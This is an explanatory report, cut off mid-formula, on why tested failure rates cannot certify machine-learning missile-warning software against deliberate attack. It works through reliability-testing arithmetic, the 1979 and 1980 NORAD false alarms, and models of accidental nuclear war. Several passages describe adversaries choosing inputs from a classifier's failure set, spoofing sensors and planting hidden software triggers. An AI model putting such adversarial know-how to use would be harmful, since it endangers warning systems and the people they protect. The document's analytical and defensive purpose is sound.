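# Why a tested failure rate cannot certify nuclear warning software against deliberate attack

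## Missile warning, failure rates and the attacker's choice of inputs

Missile warning means detecting ballistic missiles in flight early enough for a government to act before they land. The United States and Russia have run warning networks since the Cold War, and China has been building one. A false alarm may lead a nuclear-armed state to fire at a country that has done nothing, and if the network misses a real attack, the state may lose its chance to respond.

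Engineers justify their trust in critical systems, such as an airliner's flight controls, by showing that dangerous failures are rarer than, for instance, one in a billion hours. Military planners are now considering missile warning software that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and whoever buys it will want a failure rate for it too. But an airliner's sensors mostly pick up the weather and the aircraft's own motion, while some of what reaches a warning sensor comes from people who may want the software to be wrong.

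### Satellites, radars and half an hour

The first sign of a launch normally comes from infrared satellites in high orbits, which detect the heat of rocket exhaust. A large missile's engines burn for roughly three to five minutes. Computers on the ground use the brightness and motion of the exhaust plume to estimate where the missile started, where it is heading and what type it may be. Once the engines stop, the warheads coast through space giving off little heat, so the satellites generally lose track of them.

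Ground radars then track the missile. A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes to measure an object's distance. Successive pulses give its path and likely point of impact. The large American warning radars are in Alaska, Greenland and Britain and on the Atlantic and Pacific coasts. A missile has to rise above a radar's horizon before the radar can detect it, so the radars pick it up some minutes after the satellites report it.

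Warning officers check whether the infrared and radar reports agree. The American military calls this "dual phenomenology" because heat and radio echoes are different physical phenomena. The check can expose a false signal that affects only one type of sensor, such as sunlight on high cloud that looks like a plume in infrared, or a radar echo from the rising Moon. It gives less protection against faults in the computers and communication lines that carry both reports, where the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose.

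An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, and one launched from a submarine near the coast for much less, so there is little time to evaluate a warning. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) gives the American timeline under "launch under attack", a posture adopted in 1979 that lets the president fire before the enemy's warheads arrive. The launch sequence takes at least five of the 30 minutes, which leaves at most 25 for detection by satellite and radar, the operators' assessment, communication with the president and the decision itself. (The article's opening scene, in which a sergeant in 2028 has less than two minutes to evaluate a warning, is fictional.) If the sensor data indicate a threat with medium or high confidence, the White House receives an alert and the president confers with advisers, who may have to advise without knowing whether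 the warning is true.

Some of this haste is a policy choice. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles would probably survive a first strike. They favor letting the president give a delayed order that he or she can still cancel.

A missile warning system can raise a false alarm, reporting an attack when there is none, or miss an attack, reporting it late or not at all. Designers can make false alarms rarer by requiring stronger evidence before the system reports an attack, but missed attacks then become more common.

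Each error would also benefit some adversary, here meaning a person, group or state that chooses inputs or actions to make a system fail. Falcone and colleagues discuss spoofing, the injection of false data into a warning system. They expect that a nuclear peer would more likely hide real missiles, to shorten the time Washington has to decide and improve its own first strike. A terrorist group or a weaker state would more likely fake missiles, hoping to make two nuclear powers attack each other. They concede that even their slower procedure is vulnerable to an adversary who delivers a convincing false signal across several systems at once and then cuts communications.

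### Machine learning in warning by late 2026

Outsiders know little about the software inside warning systems. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, repeats the analyst John Borrie's caution that it is hard to judge the case for putting AI into current systems without declassified information about them. Public information is enough to roughly separate equipment in service from equipment that somebody wants.

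The most recent account of the equipment in service is *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group. Existing American systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. Agahi describes machine learning only as something in development or a possibility. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was likely to be a missile. The other uses Agahi describes are proposals, including matching the infrared signature of a suspected launch against known missiles and searching sensor readings for patterns that point to a broken sensor.

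The newest official document is a September 2026 request from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. It asked companies for software to combine radar, satellite imagery, video and intelligence reports into alerts about space and missile threats, each with a confidence score. According to Army Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the office wants results on screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The alerts should support both analysts and "automated workflows". Bidders should demonstrate "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing systems, which means performing better on some set of test events. The request does not show that such a system is running, or that nuclear warning would be its first use.

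In 2021, according to Tamburrini, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended using AI for early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors, partly to filter out false detections, while leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. A 2020 commentary in C4ISRNET, a defense-technology outlet, estimated that about 39 percent of the 99 American nuclear command systems then publicly identified were plausible candidates for deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. None of the planners had said they intended to use deep learning.

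In June 2026 The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argued, from contracting records and commanders' statements, that AI was entering the systems that predict a nuclear launch. Such sources are rather weak evidence of what warning systems already run, though they are good evidence of what a military wants. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, wrote in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), however, that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems continues.

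Missile launches are infrequent, so, as Falcone and colleagues point out, developers will have to train warning software on simulations, which will be only as good as the intelligence about foreign missiles behind them. A model fitted too closely to data on Russian and Chinese missiles may misclassify a new North Korean one. Developers will also have few real events to test the model against. Because the software will correctly report "no attack" day after day, its operators may come to think it more accurate than it is.

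Tamburrini adds that a system with good average accuracy still makes errors, so a human must verify each alarm, which may use up the minutes that automation was meant to save. He also describes experiments in which researchers altered images too slightly for a person to notice and caused image-recognition software to label school buses as ostriches. An adversarial input is one that somebody chooses or builds to make a system fail.

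Governments have so far made promises about a different step, the decision to launch. In 2024 the United States and China agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), China affirmed in its account of the September 2026 meeting between President Trump and President Xi that AI must stay under human control. In its own account, the United States announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither measure comes with enforcement or verification. When Xi, Trump and President Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but Xinhua's text of the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI.

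The US Congress is considering a stricter rule. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill in June that would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft would also require the Pentagon's testing office to ensure that covered military AI works "against adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon's budget request that year would cut the office's funds by two-thirds. As of mid-November, Congress had yet to negotiate and pass the final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

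Hardly anyone opposes having a human in the launch decision. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's report of an American launch to be false. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that this broad principle still needs to be turned into working safeguards. Missile warning is an obvious place to start, since a president who orders a strike because of a software error has kept human control in the sense of both the 2024 agreement and the Senate draft.

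### Failure sets and operational profiles

Suppose that a military does install a warning classifier, a learned model that labels each sensor event as missile attack or not. Call the data from one event an input, x. For some inputs the classifier gives the wrong label, and all of those together form its failure set, F. How often anyone meets a member of F depends on what the sensors pick up. The operational profile, Q, is the probability distribution over the inputs that the system will meet in use, so that Q(x) is the chance that the next input is x. The probability p that the classifier gets the next input wrong is then the sum of Q(x) over every x in F:

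p = Σ Q(x), for all x in F

Engineers report such a probability in two common forms. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour, or per input, when inputs arrive as they do in a stated kind of use. The rate per input is p, and the rate per hour is p times the number of inputs in an hour. For a system that acts only when called upon, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails on a given call. A warning system needs a failure rate for false alarms, which can happen at any time, and a probability of failure on demand for missed attacks, which can happen only during an attack.

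A toy system with ten possible inputs makes the formula concrete. All its figures are invented.

| Input | Sensor event | Correct label | Classifier's label | Q(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sunlight on high cloud | no attack | no attack | 0.30 |
| 2 | Forest fire | no attack | no attack | 0.25 |
| 3 | Gas flare at an oil field | no attack | no attack | 0.20 |
| 4 | Announced space launch | no attack | no attack | 0.12 |
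| 5 | Short-range missile test | no attack | no attack | 0.08 |
| 6 | Jet aircraft on afterburner | no attack | no attack | 0.03 |
| 7 | Meteor | no attack | no attack | 0.0189 |
| 8 | Research rocket on an unusual path | no attack | **attack** | 0.001 |
| 9 | Attack with a familiar missile | attack | attack | 0.00009 |
| 10 | Attack with a new type of missile | attack | **no attack** | 0.00001 |

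The failure set contains inputs 8 and 10. If inputs arrive at random according to Q, then p = 0.001 + 0.00001 = 0.00101, or one wrong label in about 990 inputs. At ten inputs an hour, the classifier fails roughly every four days, nearly always by raising a false alarm over a research rocket. Attacks make up 0.0001 of all inputs and missed attacks make up 0.00001, so the probability of failure on demand is 0.1. The classifier misses one attack in ten, although it labels 99.9 percent of all inputs correctly.

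Somebody who knows F can raise p by choosing the inputs, without any change to the classifier or its failure set. A group that wants a false alarm can launch a research rocket on the unusual path. This replaces Q with a profile that puts probability 1 on input 8, so p is 1. A state that owns both types of missile and wants its attack to go unreported can fire the new type, which raises the chance that the classifier misses the attack from one in ten to certainty. Even an adversary who knows nothing about F and picks among the ten inputs with equal probability will cause a failure one time in five, about 200 times the rate under Q.

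A real sensor record contains thousands of numbers, so nobody can write out F as a table, and an adversary would have to search for its members. Nobody can write out Q with much confidence either, because no country has recorded a nuclear missile attack and the rows for attacks have to come from simulation and intelligence estimates.

A test estimates the failure rate p only for the operational profile that supplied the test inputs. In a deliberate attack, the adversary chooses the profile, so a government cannot use that estimate to certify the software against such an attack.

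## Flight-control software: why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

In a fly-by-wire airliner, computers read the pilot's controls and move the rudder, elevators and other surfaces, so a software fault can leave the crew unable to steer. Engineers can predict the software's inputs fairly well, and nobody chooses them to make it fail. Few kinds of software are better suited to measuring a failure rate by testing, yet testing still falls several orders of magnitude short of showing that the software meets the required rate of one failure in a billion hours.

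The usual requirement for a critical system is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this number as reasonable. If a system just meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems. Reliability is called ultra-high when the failure rate is below about one in ten million per hour.

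Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that software can have a failure rate because chance enters through the inputs, since nobody knows when the next member of the failure set will turn up. The chance that the next input belongs to that set is p, as in the ten-input example. This is a reply to some engineers who object to software failure rates because code does not wear out, and a program that gets an input wrong today will get the same input wrong tomorrow.

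### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose that a tester draws n inputs at random from the operational profile Q, runs the program on each and sees no failure. If each input has probability p of causing a failure, independently of the others, the program gets through all n with probability (1 − p)^n. A zero-failure test uses such a run to put an upper limit on p. The tester looks for the value of p at which so clean a run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

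(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3.0, so

n ≈ 3/p

Claiming with 95 percent confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and 99 percent confidence takes about 4,600. The 95 percent means that a program with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass all 3,000 tests at most 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that this particular program is good, which also depends on what one had reason to believe before testing.

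The rule also applies to hours of operation. A program that receives K inputs an hour has a failure rate of λ = Kp per hour. Its chance of running for t hours without failing is (1 − p)^(Kt), or very nearly e^(−λt), which falls to 5 percent when t reaches 3/λ.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Years for one copy | Years for one copy at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
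| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 | 525 |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,200 | 52,500 |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 | 525,000 |

If the program fails during the test, its programmers will correct the fault. Strictly speaking, the corrected program is a new program, so its test starts again from zero.

The best-known version of this calculation, published in 1993 by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, uses slightly different assumptions. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* takes the requirement to be a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate, a tester running one copy of the system should expect to wait 1,141,550 years for a single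 failure. Running copies in parallel shortens the wait to 114,155 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000, but real projects could rarely afford more than ten.

Even that 114-year test would be unreliable. If it ends at the first failure and has a 5 percent chance of rejecting a system that meets the requirement, it has a more than 50 percent chance of accepting a system that fails ten times as often as the requirement allows. To cut that second chance to about 1 percent, the test has to run until the third failure, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

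Testers normally correct the faults they find, watch the failure rate fall and use a reliability growth model to extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a 1982 experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six stages of debugging. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities, which implies that each correction divides the failure probability by about four. At ten inputs a second, the airliner requirement is a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the line reaches after 23 corrections.

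But the testers must find the 23rd fault before they can correct it. It causes a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so at a tenth of a second per test they would wait about 340,000 years. For the experiment's other five programs, the wait would be between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The line may also underestimate the failure rate, since at the sixth stage the program failed about three times as often as the line predicts.

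Debugging slows down like this because the common faults are found early, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in about 5,000 years of running. He adds that any correction may introduce a new fault, and the failures recorded before the last correction give no information about whether it did.

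### An even chance of another thousand hours

A Bayesian wants a probability for this program instead of a confidence level for the test. Littlewood and Strigini derive one by treating the unknown failure rate λ as a random quantity. A prior distribution describes what an observer believes about λ before the test, and a posterior distribution describes the same observer's beliefs afterwards. Suppose that the prior is flat, with every rate from zero upwards equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the posterior density is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the survival probability e^(−λt) over that density gives

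P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without failing, and it would need a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more.

The flat prior can be criticized because it is not a proper probability distribution (its total is infinite) and it gives enormous weight to absurdly high failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini call it "rather unrealistic". They therefore also ask what an observer with genuine prior beliefs would have to think before the test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the program had an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the observer must already give the program a 45.8 percent chance of lasting that long, so the test adds only about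 four percentage points.

The usual basis for a strong prior is the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same kind of reasoning to a development method that has produced n successful systems out of n. If nothing was known about the method beforehand, the probability that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in eight projects, the ninth still has a one in ten chance of missing its target, and few methods have even that much documented success at ultra-high reliability.

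### Separately written programs fail together

Engineers build very reliable hardware from less reliable parts by installing several and taking a vote. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write versions from one specification. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million (p = 10⁻⁶), and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on about 3p² of inputs, or three in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about one failure in 90 million hours. A tester could measure the failure rate of each version on its own. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

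In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each version had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat. Knight and Leveson ran the versions on a million inputs, and on average a version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000. Two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the independence assumption at the 99 percent confidence level.

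Separately written versions of a program can fail on the same input because different programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood gives another reason, which would apply even if the teams had nothing in common. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, that is evidence that the input is hard and that the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

Voting still helps. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites Les Hatton's later analysis of the Knight and Leveson data, in which a majority vote of three versions was five to nine times better than a single version. If the versions had failed fully independently, the gain at their failure rate would have been nearly 500-fold.

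Testers also cannot justify the claim by measuring how often versions fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with joint failures once in ten million hours. Testers could run the system for a century, see no joint failure and conclude that the versions were independent. They would then claim a failure rate more than 300 times lower than the true one. A warning center runs a similar risk if it counts agreement between two classifiers as strong evidence of an attack. If one classifier misclassifies an unusual rocket, the other may well do the same, especially if developers trained both on the same simulations.

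### A system with one input a day

Butler and Finelli do allow an exception. What has to be large is the number of tests, and the number of hours follows from how many inputs the system receives in each. If a system gets N inputs during a mission, may fail with probability P over that mission, and takes time R to test on one input, then the expected time to the first failure in testing is about

D = R × N / P

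With R at a tenth of a second and a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours, the results are:

| Inputs in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

A zero-failure test at 95 percent confidence takes three times as long, or about four years at one input a day, and using more computers shortens it in proportion. Butler and Finelli do not expect many critical systems to benefit. An engineer cannot slow down the inputs to a flight-control computer, and systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one. Someone or something also has to check whether each answer is right.

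False alarms in missile warning may fit this exception. Suppose the classifier labels ten events an hour, as in the ten-input example, and the government will tolerate one false alarm in a century. A century contains 8.76 million events, so the zero-failure test needs about 26 million. If each takes a tenth of a second, one computer can finish in a month. Even one false alarm in a billion hours would require 30 billion tests, or about five weeks on a thousand computers. The answers are also easy to check, because the correct label for every event on record is "no attack".

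At ten events an hour, a warning network would need 300 years to record the 26 million events the test requires. Nearly all of them would therefore have to come from a simulator, and the test would measure the failure rate on the simulator's output. If the real sky produces something once in ten years that the simulator's designers never thought of, and the classifier labels it an attack, the actual false-alarm rate is ten times the permitted one. The classifier can still pass any number of simulated tests, because none of them includes that event.

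The count of ten an hour may be optimistic too. If the software examines every satellite image as it arrives, it receives inputs nearly as often as an airliner's software does. If it builds up a track over many images, its answer depends on stored data as well as the latest image. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, would treat the whole sequence since the last reset as a single input. Inputs would then be rarer, but much longer and harder to simulate faithfully.

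Testing every possible input would remove the need for statistics. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, estimates that a 32-core computer could test them all within a day for a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, about 134 million combinations. For monitoring software, he suggests testing every input on which the software should act, provided there are only a few million. A warning sensor can produce far too many inputs to test this way. Even a ten-by-ten image with 8-bit pixels has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values.

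The exception therefore applies to the arithmetic of false alarms if the software labels separate events at a low rate, but testers still have to obtain those events. Testing for missed attacks requires even fewer events. Claiming a miss rate of one in 1,000 with 99 percent confidence takes only about 4,600 attacks, but all of them have to be simulated.

### Modest targets and possible perfection

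Aviation regulators certify flight software under DO-178C, a standard that sets objectives for how developers specify, review and test their code but does not assign a failure rate to the result. Daniels and Tudor, who work in the software safety industry, think this is right. They point out that 27,012 jet airliners are in service, and that investigators have never blamed a hull loss on a passenger flight on software built to the standard's previous edition failing to meet its requirements. Where software did contribute to accidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, it met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe.

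Airlines accumulated that impressive record by carrying passengers for nearly 30 years. Littlewood accepts that software can be extremely reliable, but denies that anyone can show it before the system enters service. Time in service cannot show it for missile-warning software either, because a handful of networks facing no nuclear attacks will never build up a comparable record.

Daniels and Tudor also object that the zero-failure formula assumes the failure probability p stays the same from one run to the next. A program that mishandles February 29 could start on March 1, 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fail on February 29, 2020. A defender of the formula can answer that the test inputs left out a date that the operational profile contains, but testers can include that date only if someone thinks of it.

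Testing can support less demanding reliability targets. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The target for its reactor-shutdown software was one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the software had a simpler hardware backup. Later tests, with inputs chosen to represent real demands, supported the one-in-1,000 figure with high confidence.

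Ashmore, who worked at the British defense ministry's research laboratory, argues that even a rough figure helps engineers decide what to improve. Suppose a system fails if component C fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails with probability 10⁻⁵ and the backup with probability 10⁻². Engineers who assume an absurdly small failure probability for the software will spend their money on improving C. But if tests can justify a figure no lower than 10⁻² for the software, the software and backup both fail with probability 10⁻⁴. That is higher than C's probability of failure, so they deserve attention first.

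Bishop and colleagues ask how much a regulator can safely conclude from an expert's partial belief. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a system's probability of failure on demand is below 0.0005, but gives no further detail. The most pessimistic assumption is that there is a 99 percent chance the probability is exactly 0.0005 and a 1 percent chance the system is certain to fail. The overall probability of failure is then about 0.0105, nearly all of it due to the 1 percent of doubt. Fifty demands without a failure rule out certain failure and make very high failure rates unlikely, so the pessimistic figure drops to 0.000573. Further testing can bring it closer to 0.0005 but not below, because the expert has expressed no belief about smaller values.

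It can go lower if the expert also gives some probability to the software being perfect. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, defines perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment. An engineer may find this easier to believe of a short, simple program with a formal proof than a failure rate of one in a billion. Littlewood applies the idea to a complex primary system that fails on one demand in 10,000, paired with a simple backup that has one chance in 100 of being imperfect. He makes the worst-case assumption that an imperfect backup fails whenever the primary does. If imperfection in the backup is independent of failure in the primary, the pair's probability of failure is at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or one in a million, and nobody has to test the pair directly to establish that figure.

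This is the most promising reply for a reactor with a simple hard-wired backup, but it offers little for a learned warning classifier. Nobody can write a complete formal specification of how a missile attack appears to a sensor, and a claim that a model trained on examples is perfect would be hard to take seriously. Engineers might be able to justify some probability that a simple rule-based check behind the classifier is perfect, but only for the environment its designers had in mind.

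In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini still thought their original argument valid, twenty years after drafting it. They denied having set a fixed limit on what could be claimed for software, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible, which shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment reproduces real use and whether the program that checks the results does so correctly.

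Standards bodies have not settled the dispute. Daniels and Tudor reported in 2022 that the general industrial standard IEC 61508 recommended statistical testing for the most critical software, while aviation's DO-178C expressed no confidence in the available methods for predicting software reliability. Testers in 2026 can run many more cases in a day than Butler and Finelli could, but they still need 3/p cases to show a failure probability below p. A few thousand tests might support a more modest claim, such as the improvement over existing systems that the Pentagon asked bidders to show in September 2026.

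### The same inputs in testing and in use

All these calculations from test results, classical and Bayesian, assume that the tester draws inputs from the operational profile. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in testing must be identical to the distribution in use, not just similar. They give the example of a program with a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. That combination never appears in the program's operating history, because nobody needs the mode in normal service. A new customer's inputs match the history in every other respect but occasionally include the combination, and each time the program stops doing its job. If the combination occurs once in 1,000 inputs, p is at least 0.001, even though the operating history contains no failures.

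In a footnote, Ladkin and Littlewood consider a malicious insider who knows the combination. By sending it repeatedly, the insider could keep the program out of action almost continuously. Daniels and Tudor describe a related case in which somebody plants a hidden trigger and the software works normally for years until the right conditions occur. Littlewood and others have tried to measure security by the effort an attack requires, but (1 − p)^n has no term for effort.

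## The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Warning networks have raised false alarms in service, and the American record of them is partly public for a few years around 1980. The alarms came from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command with its warning center inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. Congress investigated and published figures on how often officers had met to assess a possible attack. Researchers have since used such figures to estimate the yearly chance that a false alarm starts a nuclear war. Their models treat false alarms as random accidents, an assumption that fits a broken chip much better than an alarm that a government sets off on purpose.

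### Test data on the live screens

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's computers indicated a mass Soviet missile attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, attributes the false alarm to test data inadvertently fed into the live warning computers. NORAD was testing new software on the same machines that processed real warnings.

Newspapers wrote that a NORAD employee had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was running as a test, and its output somehow moved to the regular warning display. After NORAD had investigated for four months, its commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that tests had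 failed to reproduce the exact fault. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The false attack also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president aboard. The Archive also links this alarm to a story in the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary. In Gates's account, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

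According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the radar sites within minutes, and found no missiles. They could recognize the error this way because the false data had entered the system after the sensors, so the sensor data was still reliable.

NORAD afterwards moved its software testing to a separate building in Colorado Springs, at a cost of $16 million. It had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm but had not received the money.

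### A faulty chip and a line of zeros

Seven months later, faulty communications equipment caused another false alarm, which Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD said by telephone that it had no sign of any launch, but Strategic Air Command still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

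The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, reports that the missile count displayed at Strategic Air Command jumped from 2 to 200, then reached 2,020 six minutes after the first false display. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and later 220 that had supposedly landed. A command aircraft took off in the Pacific after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no threat. The alert ended after 33 minutes.

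NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A chip in the device that prepared the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no missiles.

Hart and Goldwater list three reasons officers decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

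NORAD ran the computers in the same configuration again to find the fault. On June 6 the false missile warning recurred, and bomber crews started their engines again. After the first alarm, engineers had installed a program to stop such messages, but it did not catch this one. The display at Strategic Air Command had also shown 2,020 missiles for six seconds on May 28. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, although Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again.

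NORAD then removed the missile count from the test message. It added software to check that each outgoing message matched the data used to create it, and a screen that showed its officers what they were sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's report with data direct from the sensors before alerting the crews.

The investigators disagreed about the danger. Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war, since people had correctly judged the computers' reports. GAO thought the recent false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same faults could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious dispute with Moscow. Hart and Goldwater also wondered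 whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began while they were still tracing stray data.

### The conference counts

NORAD and the other command posts assessed warnings in three stages. Duty officers held a missile display conference about any event that needed evaluation. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, more senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a threat assessment conference. The third stage, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, but nobody had called one by October 1980.

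Hart and Goldwater report 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979, and 78 more about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Only four events in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference:

| Date | Apparent threat | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| October 3, 1979 | Missile from a submarine off Oregon | Radar detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit |
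| November 9, 1979 | Mass attack | Test data in the live computers |
| March 15, 1980 | Missile that might hit North America | Real Soviet missiles, fired in training |
| June 3, 1980 | Missiles from submarines and from land | Faulty chip |

GAO adds June 6 as a fifth. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, reports that the officers resolved the second chip alarm without a threat assessment conference.

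The October and March alarms began with real objects that the warning system misjudged. So did the Soviet alarm that Stanislav Petrov judged to be false. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) dates that alarm to September 1983. Common Dreams (2016), which misdates it to 1985, says a glint of sunlight caused a satellite to falsely report five missiles. Such a glint is in the failure set of whatever software interpreted the satellite's data, and a tester could in principle have included it in the operational profile.

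The false missiles in the 1979 and 1980 alarms came from test data and a faulty chip, and never passed through a sensor. A warning classifier that labeled every sensor event correctly would not have prevented these alarms. A false-alarm rate for the whole system must also include failures in the computers and communication lines behind the classifier. NORAD estimated that there were two or three of these a year, but it had not kept records.

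### From counts to the probability of war

Researchers first tried to estimate the risk of war from these counts in the 1980s. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) considered a long crisis in which both superpowers adopted "launch on warning", firing as soon as their sensors reported an attack. From NORAD's data, they concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about 50 percent of such crises.

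Marsh (1985) criticized an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a Navy lieutenant's thesis. The model counted every display conference about a possible threat as a false alarm, and assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if officers took too long to resolve one. Marsh found accidental war "not very probable" if the United States waited for stronger evidence of an attack, but significantly more likely under launch on warning.

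Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built the most detailed of these models in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. It is a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted outcome back through the combinations of events that could cause it. In the model, a false alarm in peacetime leads to war only if it reaches a threat assessment conference, officers promote it to a missile attack conference, and a leader decides to launch. In a crisis there is a shorter path, because a display conference that officers cannot resolve in time may also count as a sign of attack.

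The model treats each kind of false alarm as a Poisson process, which means that alarms arrive independently at a constant average rate. If the rate is x a year, the probability of at least one alarm in t years is

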